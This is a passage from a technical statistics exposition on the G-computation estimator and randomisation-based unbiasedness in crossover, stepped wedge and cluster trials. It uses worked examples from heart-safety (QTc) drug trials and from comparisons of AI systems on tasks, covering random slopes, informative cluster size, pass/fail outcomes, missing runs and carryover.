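The intercept takes the value 1 in both periods, so each unit contributes (c + d)(r₁ + r₂), and the equation becomes

(c + d) [S(A) + S(B)] = 0

Since c + d equals 1/(a + b), which is not zero, all the residuals together sum to zero.

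The treatment term is 1 in the period with A and 0 in the period with B. A unit in sequence AB contributes c r₁ + d r₂, and a unit in sequence BA contributes d r₁ + c r₂. In both cases this is c times the residual under A plus d times the residual under B, so the equation is

c S(A) + d S(B) = 0

The intercept equation gives S(B) = −S(A), and substituting this gives (c − d) S(A) = 0. Since c − d = 1/(a − b) is nonzero, S(A) = 0, and so S(B) = 0.

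These steps don't depend on how the data arose. Adding baselines, period effects or interactions to the model adds equations, but these two remain. The proof for more periods and measurement times uses the same steps, with matrix blocks in place of single numbers. Madsen and colleagues first show that the inverse of the covariance matrix again has the same block in every diagonal position and a second block everywhere else. The intercepts for the T measurement times then give T equations for T unknown sums, and the only solution is that every sum is zero. The effects of each treatment also give T equations whose only solution is zero.

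The proof uses the condition "each treatment exactly once" in the treatment equation. There, d multiplies the residual of the unit's other outcome, and the sum of these residuals is S(B) only because every unit's other outcome was under B. If some units received A twice, their other residual would also come from A, and the terms with d would mix residuals from both treatments in a way that we could not simplify with the intercept equation. Ordinary regression avoids this problem because it assumes no correlation, which makes d zero.

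The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. It is enough for every unit to receive each treatment k times, with the same k for all units, as in the sequences ABBA and BAAB. This extension is not in the paper. Each unit then contributes (c − d) times the sum of its residuals under A, plus k × d times the sum of all its residuals. The intercept equation makes the second part zero when summed over units, so S(A) must again be zero. If k differed between units, the second part would no longer be a multiple of the sum of all residuals, and it might not be zero.

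### Which correlation patterns qualify

The third condition allows many patterns of correlation within a period. Readings half an hour apart may be more strongly correlated than readings three hours apart, or every pair of times may have its own correlation. Between periods, the usual random effect for each volunteer produces a block B in which all entries are equal. The condition covers a widely used model from Patterson and Jones's 2006 textbook on clinical pharmacology, which combines this random effect with correlations that fade over the hours of a single period. It also covers ordinary linear regression, even though that treats all of a volunteer's readings as uncorrelated.

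The theorem does not cover working models in which correlation weakens as periods get further apart. If a volunteer's readings in periods 1 and 3 are less alike than those in periods 1 and 2, no single block B describes both pairs. The theorem also does not cover an unstructured covariance, which estimates a separate value for each pair of periods. Analysts do consider such models. For example, *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* (2019) compared compound symmetry with an unstructured covariance on simulated trials with three treatments. For working models outside the theorem, Madsen recommends the augmented estimator, which remains unbiased even where G-computation may be biased.

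The condition is on the covariance the analyst assumes, not the true covariance. The theorem therefore still applies when the analyst fits a simple random effect for each volunteer, even if the true correlation fades from period to period. Modeling the correlation more realistically can violate the condition.

How much harm this does depends on the third causal assumption. The following calculation goes beyond the paper. Suppose a trial has three treatments in three periods, all six orders are equally likely, and the working model has no interactions. The analyst assumes a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring periods and 0.25 between the first and the third. If the average effect is the same in every period, G-computation converges to it, because the treatment in each period is unrelated to everything the model gets wrong. If the effect varies, G-computation converges to an average of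 the period effects with weights in the ratio 5 : 7 : 5 instead of equal weights. The middle period gets more weight because it has a neighbouring period on each side, so under the assumed correlations its outcome is easier to predict from the other two.

Suppose a drug lengthens QTc by 6 ms in the first and last periods and by 12 ms in the middle one. The average over periods is 8 ms, but G-computation with the fading correlation approaches 144/17, or about 8.5 ms. The augmented estimator approaches 8 ms, as does G-computation with a simple random effect for each volunteer. In this setting, the wrong covariance changes the weight each period gets in the average, and this matters only if the effect differs between periods. A model with treatment-by-baseline interactions needs a separate calculation.

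### Random treatment slopes

A random effect for each volunteer allows some people to have longer QT intervals than others on any treatment, but it does not allow the drug's effect to vary between people. Senn and Hildebrand, in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, argue that statisticians have neglected this variation. They regard it, an interaction between patient and treatment, as the "dual" of carryover, which is one form of interaction between period and treatment. They think the patient-treatment interaction calls for a repeated-measures approach.

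One way to represent such differences is a random treatment slope, an additional random effect that applies only when the unit receives A:

outcome = α + Δ (if A) + unit's own level + unit's own extra response (if A) + noise

Someone comparing AI systems has the same reason to include it, since system A may beat system B by a wide margin on some tasks and lose on others.

Such a model does not satisfy the third condition as stated, because the extra response generally gives outcomes under A a different variance from outcomes under B. The variance for A comes first on the diagonal of the covariance matrix for a unit in sequence AB and second for a unit in sequence BA, so there is no common block for all periods. Madsen lists working models whose variance differs by treatment among the cases to which the theorem should ideally extend.

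The zero sums still hold. The derivation is short, though it is not in the paper or the thesis. The order of a unit's outcomes does not affect the fit, so we can list the outcome under A first for every unit, whether it came from period 1 or period 2. The working covariance is then the same matrix for all units. Its inverse has diagonal entries e for A and g for B, and both off-diagonal entries are f.

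The treatment term is 1 for the first row and 0 for the second. Subtracting it from the intercept gives a term that is 0 for the first row and 1 for the second. Weighted least squares must therefore satisfy both

e S(A) + f S(B) = 0

f S(A) + g S(B) = 0

The inverse matrix is itself invertible, so the only solution is S(A) = S(B) = 0. With more treatments, there is one equation and one unknown sum for each treatment. With several measurement times, there is one equation and one unknown sum for each combination of treatment and time. The sums are again all zero, so G-computation still equals the augmented estimator.

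The argument works for any invertible covariance matrix that is the same for all units once each unit's outcomes are ordered by treatment. The pattern in the theorem meets this condition because reordering the periods leaves it unchanged. Correlation that fades as periods get further apart does not meet it when there are three or more periods. Two treatments are then adjacent in some sequences and two periods apart in others, so their assumed correlation differs between units. A random slope on the baseline also fails, because it makes the covariance depend on each unit's own baselines.

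Analysts can estimate random treatment slopes only if they measure each unit more than once under each treatment, because with a single outcome they cannot separate a unit's extra response from noise. The zero sums still hold if the number of repetitions is the same for all units and treatments and the remaining noise is independent.

### A reanalysis of 39 volunteers

Madsen and colleagues applied the estimators to a public data set from Patterson and Jones's textbook. They excluded two of its 41 volunteers because of missing data. Each of the others took a placebo and three active treatments, C, D and E, of which E was the positive control. The investigators took three readings before the dose and three more at each of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 hours after it. The analysis used the average of the three readings at each time.

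The team fitted twelve working models, combining four ways of predicting the outcome with three covariance structures for readings within a period. The most elaborate prediction follows a recommendation in the literature. It uses both the baseline of the current period and the volunteer's average baseline over all periods, and allows period effects and baseline slopes to differ between measurement times. The second omits only the average baseline. The third also omits the period effects and uses a single baseline slope for all times. The fourth omits the average baseline and the period effects but lets the slope depend on the treatment. For the covariance, the team either estimated all variances and correlations freely, assumed that correlation fades with time, or assumed that all readings are independent.

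The table gives the results for treatment E four hours after the dose. Ranges cover the three covariances, and the last two columns come from simulated trials.

| Working model | Estimate (ms) | Standard error | Standard deviation in simulations | Coverage of 95% intervals in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and average baseline, with period effects | 8.11–8.32 | 1.49–1.54 | 1.48 | 0.947–0.954 |
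| Baseline, with period effects | 8.09–8.22 | 1.48–1.52 | 1.49–1.52 | 0.945–0.952 |
| Baseline with one slope | 8.30–8.49 | 1.43–1.44 | 1.48–1.51 | 0.951–0.954 |
| Baseline with a slope for each treatment | 8.29–8.43 | 1.40–1.43 | 1.47–1.50 | 0.939–0.951 |
| None (simple difference) | 8.18 | 2.05 | 1.94 | 0.952 |

The twelve estimates lie between 8.09 and 8.49 ms, so the choice of model changes the estimate by at most 0.4 ms, far less than the standard error of about 1.5 ms. The simple difference falls in the same range but has a standard error of 2.05 ms. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.03 to 12.33 ms, compared with 5.22 to 11.42 ms for the most elaborate model with freely estimated correlations.

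The models' estimates differ more for treatment D after half an hour, ranging from 4.93 to 6.23 ms. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over repeated randomisations. Two unbiased estimators can still give different estimates in any one trial.

For treatment C, correcting for baselines raises the estimate half an hour after the dose from 2.66 ms, the simple difference, to 4.16 ms in the model with a single slope and independent readings. The gap is also 1.50 ms at each of the four later times. This is because the zero sums imply that, for this model, G-computation equals the simple difference minus the slope times the difference in average baselines, and neither the slope nor the baseline difference changes over the hours after the dose. If higher baselines predict higher readings, volunteers must by chance have had lower baselines before C than before the placebo,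 which made C look safer than it was. For E the gap is only about 0.25 ms.

Analysts of mixed models traditionally report differences in "least squares means" instead of G-computation estimates. The two are the same for models without interactions but can differ for more complex models, such as the one with a slope for each treatment. Madsen and colleagues argue that in that case least squares means lack a proper causal interpretation in any meaningful population.

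### 10,000 simulated trials

A reanalysis of real data cannot reveal bias because nobody knows the true effect, so the team simulated 10,000 trials with known effects. They drew baselines from a normal distribution fitted to the real baselines. They generated outcomes from the most elaborate of the four predictions, with freely estimated correlations within each period, so models that leave out the average baseline or assume a simpler correlation are wrong for these trials.

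For treatment E at four hours, the average error was 0.01 to 0.02 ms for all twelve models and for the simple difference. Chance alone can explain errors of this size, since an average over 10,000 estimates with a standard deviation of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.015. Across all three treatments and five time points, the average error never exceeded 0.03 ms in either direction.

The standard deviation of the estimates was about 1.5 ms with a working model and 1.94 ms without one. A trial analysed with the simple difference would need about 70% more volunteers to match the models' precision. Almost all of this gain came from including the current baseline. Adding the average baseline, which is in the true model, reduced the standard deviation by at most 0.04 ms, and modelling the correlation had a similarly small effect. Madsen and colleagues suspect that working models improve precision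 in general, but they have not proved it for crossover trials.

The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 93.9% to 95.4% of the simulated trials. These intervals used standard errors that do not rely on the working model being correct and that were adjusted for the small number of volunteers.

These simulations are a mild test of misspecification. The average baseline barely improves the predictions, so a model that omits it is only slightly wrong, and the simulated outcomes are normally distributed and depend linearly on the baselines. The support for using G-computation with badly wrong models comes from the proof, which doesn't depend on how wrong the model is. The simulations also don't test the causal assumptions, because the generating model gives each treatment the same effect in every period and has no carryover between periods.

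## What the guarantee does not cover

The augmented estimator is exactly unbiased only if its predictions come from other data, but analysts usually fit the working model to the same outcomes they are analysing. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless call the estimator "unbiased by construction" and conclude that G-computation, which equals it under the theorem's conditions, is unbiased too. The theorem covers the estimate but not its standard error, and it requires an outcome from every unit under every treatment.

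### Bias in small experiments

A small invented example shows the bias. Four units each receive A and B, in an order decided by a coin toss. Unit 1 has a high baseline in period 1 and unit 2 has one in period 2. In a high-baseline period the outcome would be 10 under A and 0 under B, and in all other periods it would be 0 under both. A would therefore help one unit in four in each period, so the average effect is 2.5. The analyst fits the model

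outcome = α + Δ (if A) + b (if the baseline is high)

with a random effect for each unit. Only the coin tosses for units 1 and 2 matter:

| Units that get A in their high-baseline period | Probability | Simple difference | G-computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 5 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the outcome is 10 in exactly the two periods with a high baseline, so the model attributes all of it to the baseline. The g-computation estimate averages half the true effect, however large the assumed correlation. The correction for baselines does not average zero because the slope b is steepest when A falls in the high-baseline periods.

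The bias shrinks quickly as units are added. When half the units have one high-baseline period and the analyst uses ordinary regression, the G-computation estimate averages 2.31 with 20 units and 2.47 with 100. Even with 20 units, it is more accurate than the simple difference, with a root-mean-square error of 0.33 against 0.79.

This bias arises because the effect of A depends on the baseline. If A adds the same amount to every outcome, the bias is exactly zero, for the same reason as in the eight-query example. Madsen and colleagues simulated trials with constant effects, so the tiny average errors they found are not evidence about the bias when effects vary.

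An analyst who needs an exactly unbiased estimator can predict each unit's outcomes with a model fitted to all the other units, then use those predictions in the augmented estimator. If the units' sequences are assigned independently, a unit's own assignment cannot influence its predictions, so the correction again has mean zero.

For trials that give each unit one treatment, Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025), in *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, derived the leading term of the bias. It vanishes if the working model is correct. If the analyst fits a separate regression in each arm, its size in arm A is at most

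(1/P(A) − 1) × (number of coefficients) × (largest error of the model) / n

If 100 units are split equally between two arms, the model has five coefficients per arm, and its predicted success rates are wrong by at most 10 percentage points, then the leading term of the bias in an arm's estimated success rate is at most half a percentage point. A more flexible model reduces the largest prediction error but has more coefficients, so it can raise or lower this bound.

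Zhang, Liu and Chu also simulated pass/fail trials with 60 to 180 patients and up to ten covariates. With at least 120 patients or fewer than six covariates, ordinary G-computation had nearly the same bias as their five corrected versions. A worse problem in small trials is that logistic regression can fail to produce an estimate. In a subgroup of 48 patients from a trial of two schedules for tapering off an opioid medication, one covariate's coefficient was estimated at −18.68, a sign that the best-fitting value was infinite. Firth's correction, a standard remedy, keeps the coefficients finite, but the residuals in each arm then no longer sum to zero, and G-computation underestimates the effect. After fixing this, the team estimated a difference of 22.7 percentage points with a standard error of 13.4, compared with 23.8 and 14.0 without covariates.

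### Standard errors need their own justification

Regression software normally computes standard errors as if the working model were correct. Under the theorem, the estimate in the bed-wetting trial remains unbiased even if the analyst ignores the correlation between a child's two outcomes. But with a correlation of 0.6, the reported standard error would be about 1.6 times (1/√0.4) what it should be.

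Standard errors can also come out too small. Suppose two systems each attempt each of 50 tasks 20 times. System A's advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated runs of the same system on the same task vary with a standard deviation of 20. If the 50 tasks are a sample from a larger population, the correct standard error is √((100 + 2 × 400/20)/50), or 1.67 points. A model with a random effect for each task but no random treatment slope would give about 0.92, because it treats the 20 repetitions as nearly as informative as new tasks.

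The remedy is to measure how much the units' contributions to the estimate actually vary. A unit's influence function is approximately n times the amount by which that unit moves the estimate away from the true value. For a model with a single baseline slope, the influence function is the unit's residual on the drug minus its residual on placebo. In the four-volunteer QTc example, these differences are −4, 4, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 32. Dividing by n² = 16 gives a variance of 2 and a standard error of 1.41 ms. Statisticians call this a sandwich variance because the general formula places the observed variation between two copies of another matrix. It doesn't require a correct working model, but the units must be independent.

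The variance estimate tends to be too small when there are few units. Madsen and colleagues therefore divide by n(n − 1) instead of n² and use a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four volunteers, this widens the 95% interval from 5.2–10.8 ms to 2.8–13.2 ms. With 39 volunteers, it widens the interval by only about 5%.

Even with this correction, standard errors can be too small. In the simulations by Madsen and colleagues, the model with a separate baseline slope for each treatment and freely estimated correlations had an average standard error of 1.38 ms, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.48 ms. Zhang, Liu and Chu multiply each residual by one plus its leverage, which measures how strongly an outcome affects its own prediction. They warn that this can make intervals too wide when there are few covariates relative to the number of units. Another option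 is the jackknife, which repeats the whole analysis with one unit left out each time and computes the variance from the spread of the results.

### Effects that change over time

If a treatment's effect differs between periods, G-computation estimates the average of the period effects. Jiang and Ding think a constant effect is often too strong an assumption. In support of this view, Wang, Wang and Li (2024), in *How to achieve model-robust inference in stepped wedge trials with model-based methods?*, reanalysed blood pressure data from a trial of a mobile health programme at 18 health centres in rural India and found strong evidence that the effect changed with calendar time. One likely reason is a heatwave during the first stage of the rollout.

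An estimate has this simple interpretation only in some designs. The Indian trial was a stepped wedge trial, in which groups of people, called clusters, switch from the old treatment to the new one at random times and never switch back. A company that moves its teams one after another from an old AI system to a new one, in random order, uses the same design. In its smallest form it looks like this:

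| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early clusters | old | new | new |
| Late clusters | old | old | new |

Suppose the new treatment adds 2 points in a cluster's first period of use and 8 in its second, perhaps because staff learn to use it. The analyst fits a model with a level for each cluster, a level for each period and one constant treatment effect. Least squares then converges to

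1.5 × (effect in the first period of use) − 0.5 × (effect in the second)

which is 3 − 4 = −1. The treatment helps in every period, yet the estimate is negative. The cause is period 3, when the late clusters switch and the model uses the early clusters as their comparison group. The early clusters gain 6 points in that period because they are still learning, and this gain counts against the treatment.

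Wang, Wang and Li proved that linear mixed models give consistent estimates in stepped wedge trials if they have the right treatment-effect structure, meaning that they let the effect vary with calendar time, duration of use or both, as it does in reality. The covariates, random effects and noise distribution may all be wrong. With the wrong treatment-effect structure, the estimate converges to a weighted average whose weights can be negative, as in the example. In their simulations of effects that grow with use, models with a constant effect were severely biased. Models with the right structure had negligible bias, but their model-based 95% intervals contained the truth 5 to 12 percentage points less often than they should, while intervals from the sandwich variance had accurate coverage.

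The consequences depend on which kind of variation the analyst overlooks. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that a constant-effect model is fairly robust when effects vary only with calendar time. But a model that averages over calendar time when the effect depends on duration, or the reverse, can converge to a value with the wrong sign. The safest choice is to estimate a separate effect for each combination of period and duration, then average them with weights the analyst chooses, but this requires more data.

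Crossover designs avoid most of this difficulty because both treatments are in use in every period. Lee and Li (2026) proved in *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* that, in a cluster crossover trial, a model with a constant effect and a fixed level for each cluster consistently estimates the average of the period effects, even if those effects differ. This agrees with Madsen and colleagues' result for individual units. If the effect depends on how long a unit has used a treatment, Lee and Li's result applies only if the design fixes that duration in each period. In a standard crossover trial, such an effect would be a form of carryover.

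### Units of different sizes

In the theorem, every unit supplies the same number of outcomes, but code bases, users and hospitals usually supply different numbers. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns each code base to system A or B. Half the code bases have 90 tasks each, on which A is better by 2 points, and half have 10 tasks each, on which A is better by 10 points. The average effect is 2.8 points per task but 6 points per code base. Statisticians call cluster size informative when outcomes or treatment effects depend on it.

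A linear mixed model with a random effect for each code base estimates neither average. It gives a code base with N tasks the weight N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the estimated correlation between tasks from the same code base. If ρ is 0.1, the weights are 9.1 and 5.3, and the estimate converges to 4.9 points. A different ρ would change this value even if the effects stayed the same.

Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, repair this by adding two terms to the model, the size N and its interaction with treatment, followed by G-computation. Each task counts equally in the fit for the average per task, and each cluster counts equally for the average per cluster. They proved that the result is consistent even if the true effect does not change linearly with size. The reason is a simple identity. Without the new terms, the equations for the coefficients involve the factor 1/(1 + (N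 − 1)ρ). The new terms supply the same equations multiplied by N, and

(1 − ρ) × 1/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) + ρ × N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 1

so a combination of the two sets of equations no longer contains the unwanted weights.

That proof is for trials in which each cluster receives one treatment. Crossover trials have more possible averages, because the number of outcomes can also differ between periods. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (Lee, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four averages, taken over individuals, clusters, periods, and combinations of cluster and period. Analysts often use a mixed model in which outcomes from the same cluster are more strongly correlated within a period than between periods. With informative sizes, this model is not consistent for any of these averages, whether or not the analyst weights the data by size. Ordinary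 regression with suitable weights is consistent for each of them.

A simpler solution is to average each unit's outcomes within a period before fitting the model. Each unit then has one outcome per period, so the theorem applies again, and large and small units get equal weight.

### Pass/fail outcomes

Many tests of AI systems record only success or failure. A natural working model is the logistic mixed model, which adds a random effect to logistic regression:

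log odds of success = α + Δ (if system A) + task's own level

Even if this model is true, Δ does not measure the difference in success rates. Suppose half the tasks have a log odds of success of 2 under system B and half have −2, and that A raises the log odds by 1 on every task. B succeeds on 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. A succeeds on 95% and 27%, or 61% overall. The difference is 11 percentage points. An analyst who applied Δ = 1 to a typical task with even odds would predict a rise from 50% to 73%, more than twice as large. The overall success rates differ by only 0.45 in log odds, compared with Δ = 1. Freedman's simulation shows a similar gap, and *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) also describes it for logistic mixed models.

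G-computation solves the problem if the model is correct and the analyst averages the predicted probabilities over the tasks' levels as well as the covariates. Setting every task's level to zero would repeat the mistake above.

Averaging alone offers no guarantee if the model is wrong. Fitting a logistic mixed model by maximum likelihood makes a kind of residual sum to zero under each system, but the predictions in those residuals use an estimate of the task's level that depends on the task's observed outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the assignment, so randomisation no longer balances the predictions. If the analyst instead averages over all possible levels, the predictions depend only on covariates, but the residuals need not sum to zero.

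Proofs exist for several alternatives:

| Working model | What is proved when the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| Linear mixed model fitted to 0s and 1s | Madsen and colleagues' theorem applies, since it makes no assumption about how outcomes are distributed |
| Logistic regression without random effects | G-computation is consistent in cluster and stepped wedge trials if the analyst treats outcomes as uncorrelated |
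| Regression for counts with a fixed level for each cluster | G-computation is consistent in stepped wedge and crossover trials of clusters, again treating outcomes as uncorrelated |
| Logistic mixed model | No general result |

The stepped wedge results still require the treatment-effect structure to be right. The second row also holds for an ordinary crossover trial, because logistic regression makes the residuals sum to zero under each treatment. The paper by Madsen and colleagues does not include this extension.

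Wang, Wang and Li state that their theory does not cover generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic mixed model, because the equations often have no convenient form. They also simulated data from a logistic mixed model to compare methods for estimating the odds ratio between overall success rates. Conventional estimates from logistic mixed models had relatively large bias, and with many clusters their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Linear mixed models and logistic regression without random effects, each followed by G-computation, had negligible bias.

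An analyst can still make predictions with a logistic mixed model and then correct them with the average residual under each treatment, as the augmented estimator does. *Model-robust standardization in stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2025) includes logistic mixed models among the working models for this type of correction. The simplest choice for a difference in success rates is the linear mixed model. It may predict a success probability of 1.04 for some task, but this does not bias the average difference in a large experiment.

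### Missing runs

Randomisation balances the runs that an experimenter assigns, but some of those runs may not finish. Madsen and colleagues note that missing data can undo the balance, but they expect little missing data in heart safety trials, where healthy volunteers are paid to take part. AI agents leave runs unfinished when they crash, run out of budget or exceed time limits, and this often happens more on hard tasks.

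Suppose two systems attempt 60 easy and 40 hard tasks, and with unlimited time each would solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. System A exceeds the time limit on half the hard tasks. If the evaluator drops those runs, A's success rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%, and A appears to be 9 points better than B. Dropping B's runs on the same 20 tasks makes the comparison fair, but only for the tasks that A finishes.

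Whether the evaluator can recover the original comparison depends on why the runs are missing:

- If they are missing completely at random, for example because of unrelated server failures, the remaining runs are still a random sample. The simple difference between the two averages is then valid.
- If the chance of a time-out depends only on recorded facts such as difficulty, statisticians call the data "missing at random". In the example, counting each of A's finished hard runs twice restores its rate of 66%. G-computation also works if the outcome model is correct.
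- If runs that were going to fail are more likely to time out, neither remedy works. Suppose all 20 of A's time-outs would have been failures. A then has 12 successes among its 20 finished hard runs, and counting these twice gives an overall rate of 78%.

The second and third cases have the same number of time-outs at each difficulty level, so the evaluator cannot use those counts to tell them apart. The theorem allows the outcome model to be wrong when the data are complete, but in the second case, where data are missing at random, G-computation needs the model to be right. Weighting avoids this requirement but needs a correct model of which runs finish. Both methods need some finished runs of every type, as with the router's log.

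Clustered data create a similar problem. *Model-robust and efficient covariate adjustment for cluster-randomized experiments* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) shows that G-computation can be biased if the number of observed outcomes depends on both the treatment and characteristics of the cluster. The paper's alternative estimator uses three auxiliary models and is consistent if any two are correct. It still assumes that, given the number of outcomes observed in a cluster, which ones are observed is random.

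Lost runs can also leave some treatment orders with more runs than others. In simulated crossover trials with no treatment effect, *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* found that omitting period effects from the model was harmless when equal numbers of subjects received each order. When three times as many subjects received one order as the other, the omission produced too many false positives, especially with 200 subjects. Including period effects kept the false positive rate near 5%.

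Evaluators of AI systems can count a time-out as a failure, an option that drug trials often lack. No outcome is then missing, so randomisation again protects the comparison. In the first version of the example, A solves 60% of the tasks within the limit and B solves 66%. Counting time-outs as failures changes the estimand from success with unlimited time to success within the time limit, which is often what a user cares about.

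## Carryover and what a crossover design can identify

The theorem of Madsen and colleagues assumes that earlier treatments do not affect later outcomes or baselines. If they do, an AB/BA experiment can give the wrong answer no matter how many units it has, and the choice of working model starts to matter.

### Two systems in four sequences

Suppose an evaluator compares two coding systems, A and B, on a large number of code bases. The code base is the unit, and in each period one system attempts one task in it. Success in period 2 depends on both systems, perhaps because the first one leaves notes that the second can use. In this invented example, the success rates would be:

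| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 60% | 82% |
| AB | 60% | 62% |
| BA | 40% | 66% |
| BB | 40% | 46% |

A is 20 points better than B in period 1. It is also 20 points better in period 2, whether A worked on the code base first (82 − 62) or B did (66 − 46). This 20-point difference is the immediate effect, the effect of the current system with the history held fixed. The carryover is 16 points, because either system does 16 points better in period 2 if it follows A instead of B (82 − 66 and 62 − 46).

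An AB/BA experiment provides only the two middle rows. Its period 1 comparison is correct, at 60 − 40 = 20 points. In period 2, A succeeds on 66% of the code bases that B worked on first, and B succeeds on 62% of those that A worked on first. A's lead shrinks to 4 points because B now benefits from following A. The half-difference used in the bed-wetting trial averages the two periods and gives 12 points.

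The general formula takes one line of algebra. Write Y₂(AB) for the average outcome in period 2 after the sequence AB, and likewise for the others. The comparison in period 2 is

Y₂(BA) − Y₂(AB) = [Y₂(BA) − Y₂(BB)] − [Y₂(AB) − Y₂(BB)]

The first bracket is the immediate effect after B, and the second is the carryover when B is the current system. Inserting Y₂(AA) instead of Y₂(BB) gives the immediate effect after A minus the carryover when A is the current system. The comparison in period 2 is therefore too low by the full carryover. Period 1 has no such error, so

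mean of the pooled estimate = average immediate effect − ½ × carryover

If the effects differ by history, each term for period 2 is the average of its two versions. In the example, the formula gives 20 − 8 = 12.

Carryover can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose A and B do the current task equally well, but A leaves code bases in a state that lowers the next system's score by 16 points. The pooled estimate would then put A 8 points ahead, because in period 2 only B works on code that A left behind.

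Shi and Ye define the effect in period 2 differently, by comparing units that stay on A with units that stay on B. In the example this effect is 82 − 46 = 36 points. Averaging it with the 20-point effect from period 1 gives 28 points, so by their definition the pooled estimate is 16 points too low rather than 8. Their estimand suits a company that will use the same system for a long time and wants to include carryover, while the immediate effect suits one choosing a system for the next task.

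### Where the theorem breaks

Carryover does not change the equations that fit the model, so the residuals still sum to zero under each treatment and G-computation still equals the augmented estimator. But the theorem also requires the simple difference to be unbiased and the baseline correction to average zero, and carryover can break both conditions. In the example, the simple difference averages 12 instead of 20.

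The correction averages to zero only if each period's treatment is independent of that period's baseline. In an AB/BA experiment, the first treatment determines the second. So if the first treatment changes the baseline at the start of period 2, that baseline is also related to the second treatment.

The size of the resulting error is easy to derive, although the paper by Madsen and colleagues does not cover this case. Suppose that the baseline in period 2 is higher by g on average after A than after B, and that the working model adds b points to the prediction for each point of baseline. In period 2, the units on A are those that had B first, so their predictions are lower by bg because of their baselines. In period 1 there is no such gap. Averaged over the two periods, the correction is −bg/2, and subtracting it gives

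mean of G-computation = mean of the simple difference + bg/2

in large samples, where b is the value that the fitted slope approaches.

Suppose the evaluator records the percentage of automated tests that pass at the start of each period, and that in period 2 it averages 70 after A and 50 after B. Then g is 20, and the estimate depends on the slope:

| Slope b | Limit of the G-computation estimate |
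|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 24 |

Without carryover, g would be zero and every slope would give the same limit, which is why a wrong model did no harm. Here only a slope of 0.8 gives the correct answer, because 0.8 × 20 accounts for all 16 points of carryover. Least squares need not produce that slope, because the fitted slope also reflects lasting differences between code bases. Those with many passing tests may be easier to work on for other reasons.

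Adjusting for a contaminated baseline can bias an otherwise unbiased estimate. Suppose the washout in a heart safety trial is slightly too short. The drug still raises the next period's baseline by 5 ms, but this effect disappears before staff measure the outcome four hours later. The outcomes then have no carryover, and the simple difference is unbiased. With a slope of 0.6, as in the four-volunteer example, G-computation would overstate the drug's effect by 0.6 × 5/2, or 1.5 ms.

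Covariates recorded before the first period don't cause this problem, because no treatment can have changed them. Shi and Ye prove that adjusting for them, with a separate regression in each sequence, doesn't change the value the pooled estimate converges to, so any bias from carryover remains. They also prove that this adjustment never makes the estimate less precise in large samples. For baselines that an earlier treatment may have changed, they recommend methods designed for treatments that vary over time, which include the g-formula.

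### What two and four sequences identify

Jiang and Ding define effects so that they can depend on earlier treatments. There is one immediate effect in period 1, two in period 2 (one after A and one after B) and four in period 3, for a total of 2ᵀ − 1 over T periods. A carryover effect compares two sequences that differ only in an earlier treatment.

Which of these effects an experiment can estimate depends on the sequences it includes. Jiang and Ding consider estimators that are weighted sums of the average outcomes in each sequence and period. Without assumptions about carryover, only one of these is unbiased for the effect in period 1 of an AB/BA experiment, the comparison of the two groups in that period. None is unbiased for the immediate effects in period 2 or for the carryover.

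The example shows why. An AB/BA experiment yields four success rates, here 60, 40, 62 and 66. These are consistent with a constant immediate effect of 20 points and a carryover of 16, but equally consistent with no carryover and an advantage for A that falls from 20 points in period 1 to 4 in period 2. In the second case, 12 is the correct average of the two effects. More data would make the four rates more precise but wouldn't help determine which explanation is true.

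Some analysts add a carryover term to the regression. In an AB/BA experiment, the model then has four coefficients (an intercept, a period effect, a treatment effect and a carryover effect), so it fits the four group-by-period averages exactly. In the example, it gives a treatment effect of 20 and a carryover effect of 16. But the 20 is the difference between the groups in period 1, so the second period no longer helps to estimate the treatment effect. The 16 is the carryover effect only if the immediate treatment effect is the same in both periods.

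Adding the sequences AA and BB solves the identification problem, because every effect in period 2 is then a difference between two randomly assigned groups. Comparing AA with AB gives the immediate effect after A, and comparing AA with BA gives the carryover when A is the current system. But these comparisons are between different units, so each unit's own level no longer cancels. With 100 code bases per sequence, the estimate of the 16-point average carryover would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

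### Restricted least squares

For designs with other sets of sequences, Jiang and Ding propose a general procedure:

1. Give every combination of sequence and period its own coefficient, which stands for the average outcome there. Include sequences that the experiment did not use if the estimand refers to them.
2. Write each assumption as an equation between coefficients. "No carryover" in period 2, for example, means that AA and BA have the same coefficient, and so do AB and BB.
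3. Check that the data and the equations together determine all the coefficients.
4. Fit the coefficients by weighted least squares, subject to the equations, and compute a sandwich variance.

With two periods and four possible treatment sequences, there are eight coefficients to estimate. An AB/BA experiment supplies four averages. Assuming that later treatments do not affect earlier outcomes adds two equations, for a total of six pieces of information. Ruling out carryover adds two more, which is just enough to estimate a separate effect for each period. Assuming that the effect is constant adds a ninth piece of information, so the analyst can combine the two periods in the most precise way and test whether the assumptions fit the data.

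Jiang and Ding prove that the estimator is unbiased for any fixed choice of weights, even if the weights reflect the wrong correlations. In large samples, the sandwich variance is right or too large. If the analyst estimates the weights from the data, the guarantees hold in large samples. The equations need to hold only on average over units, so the results still hold when carryover helps some units and harms others equally.

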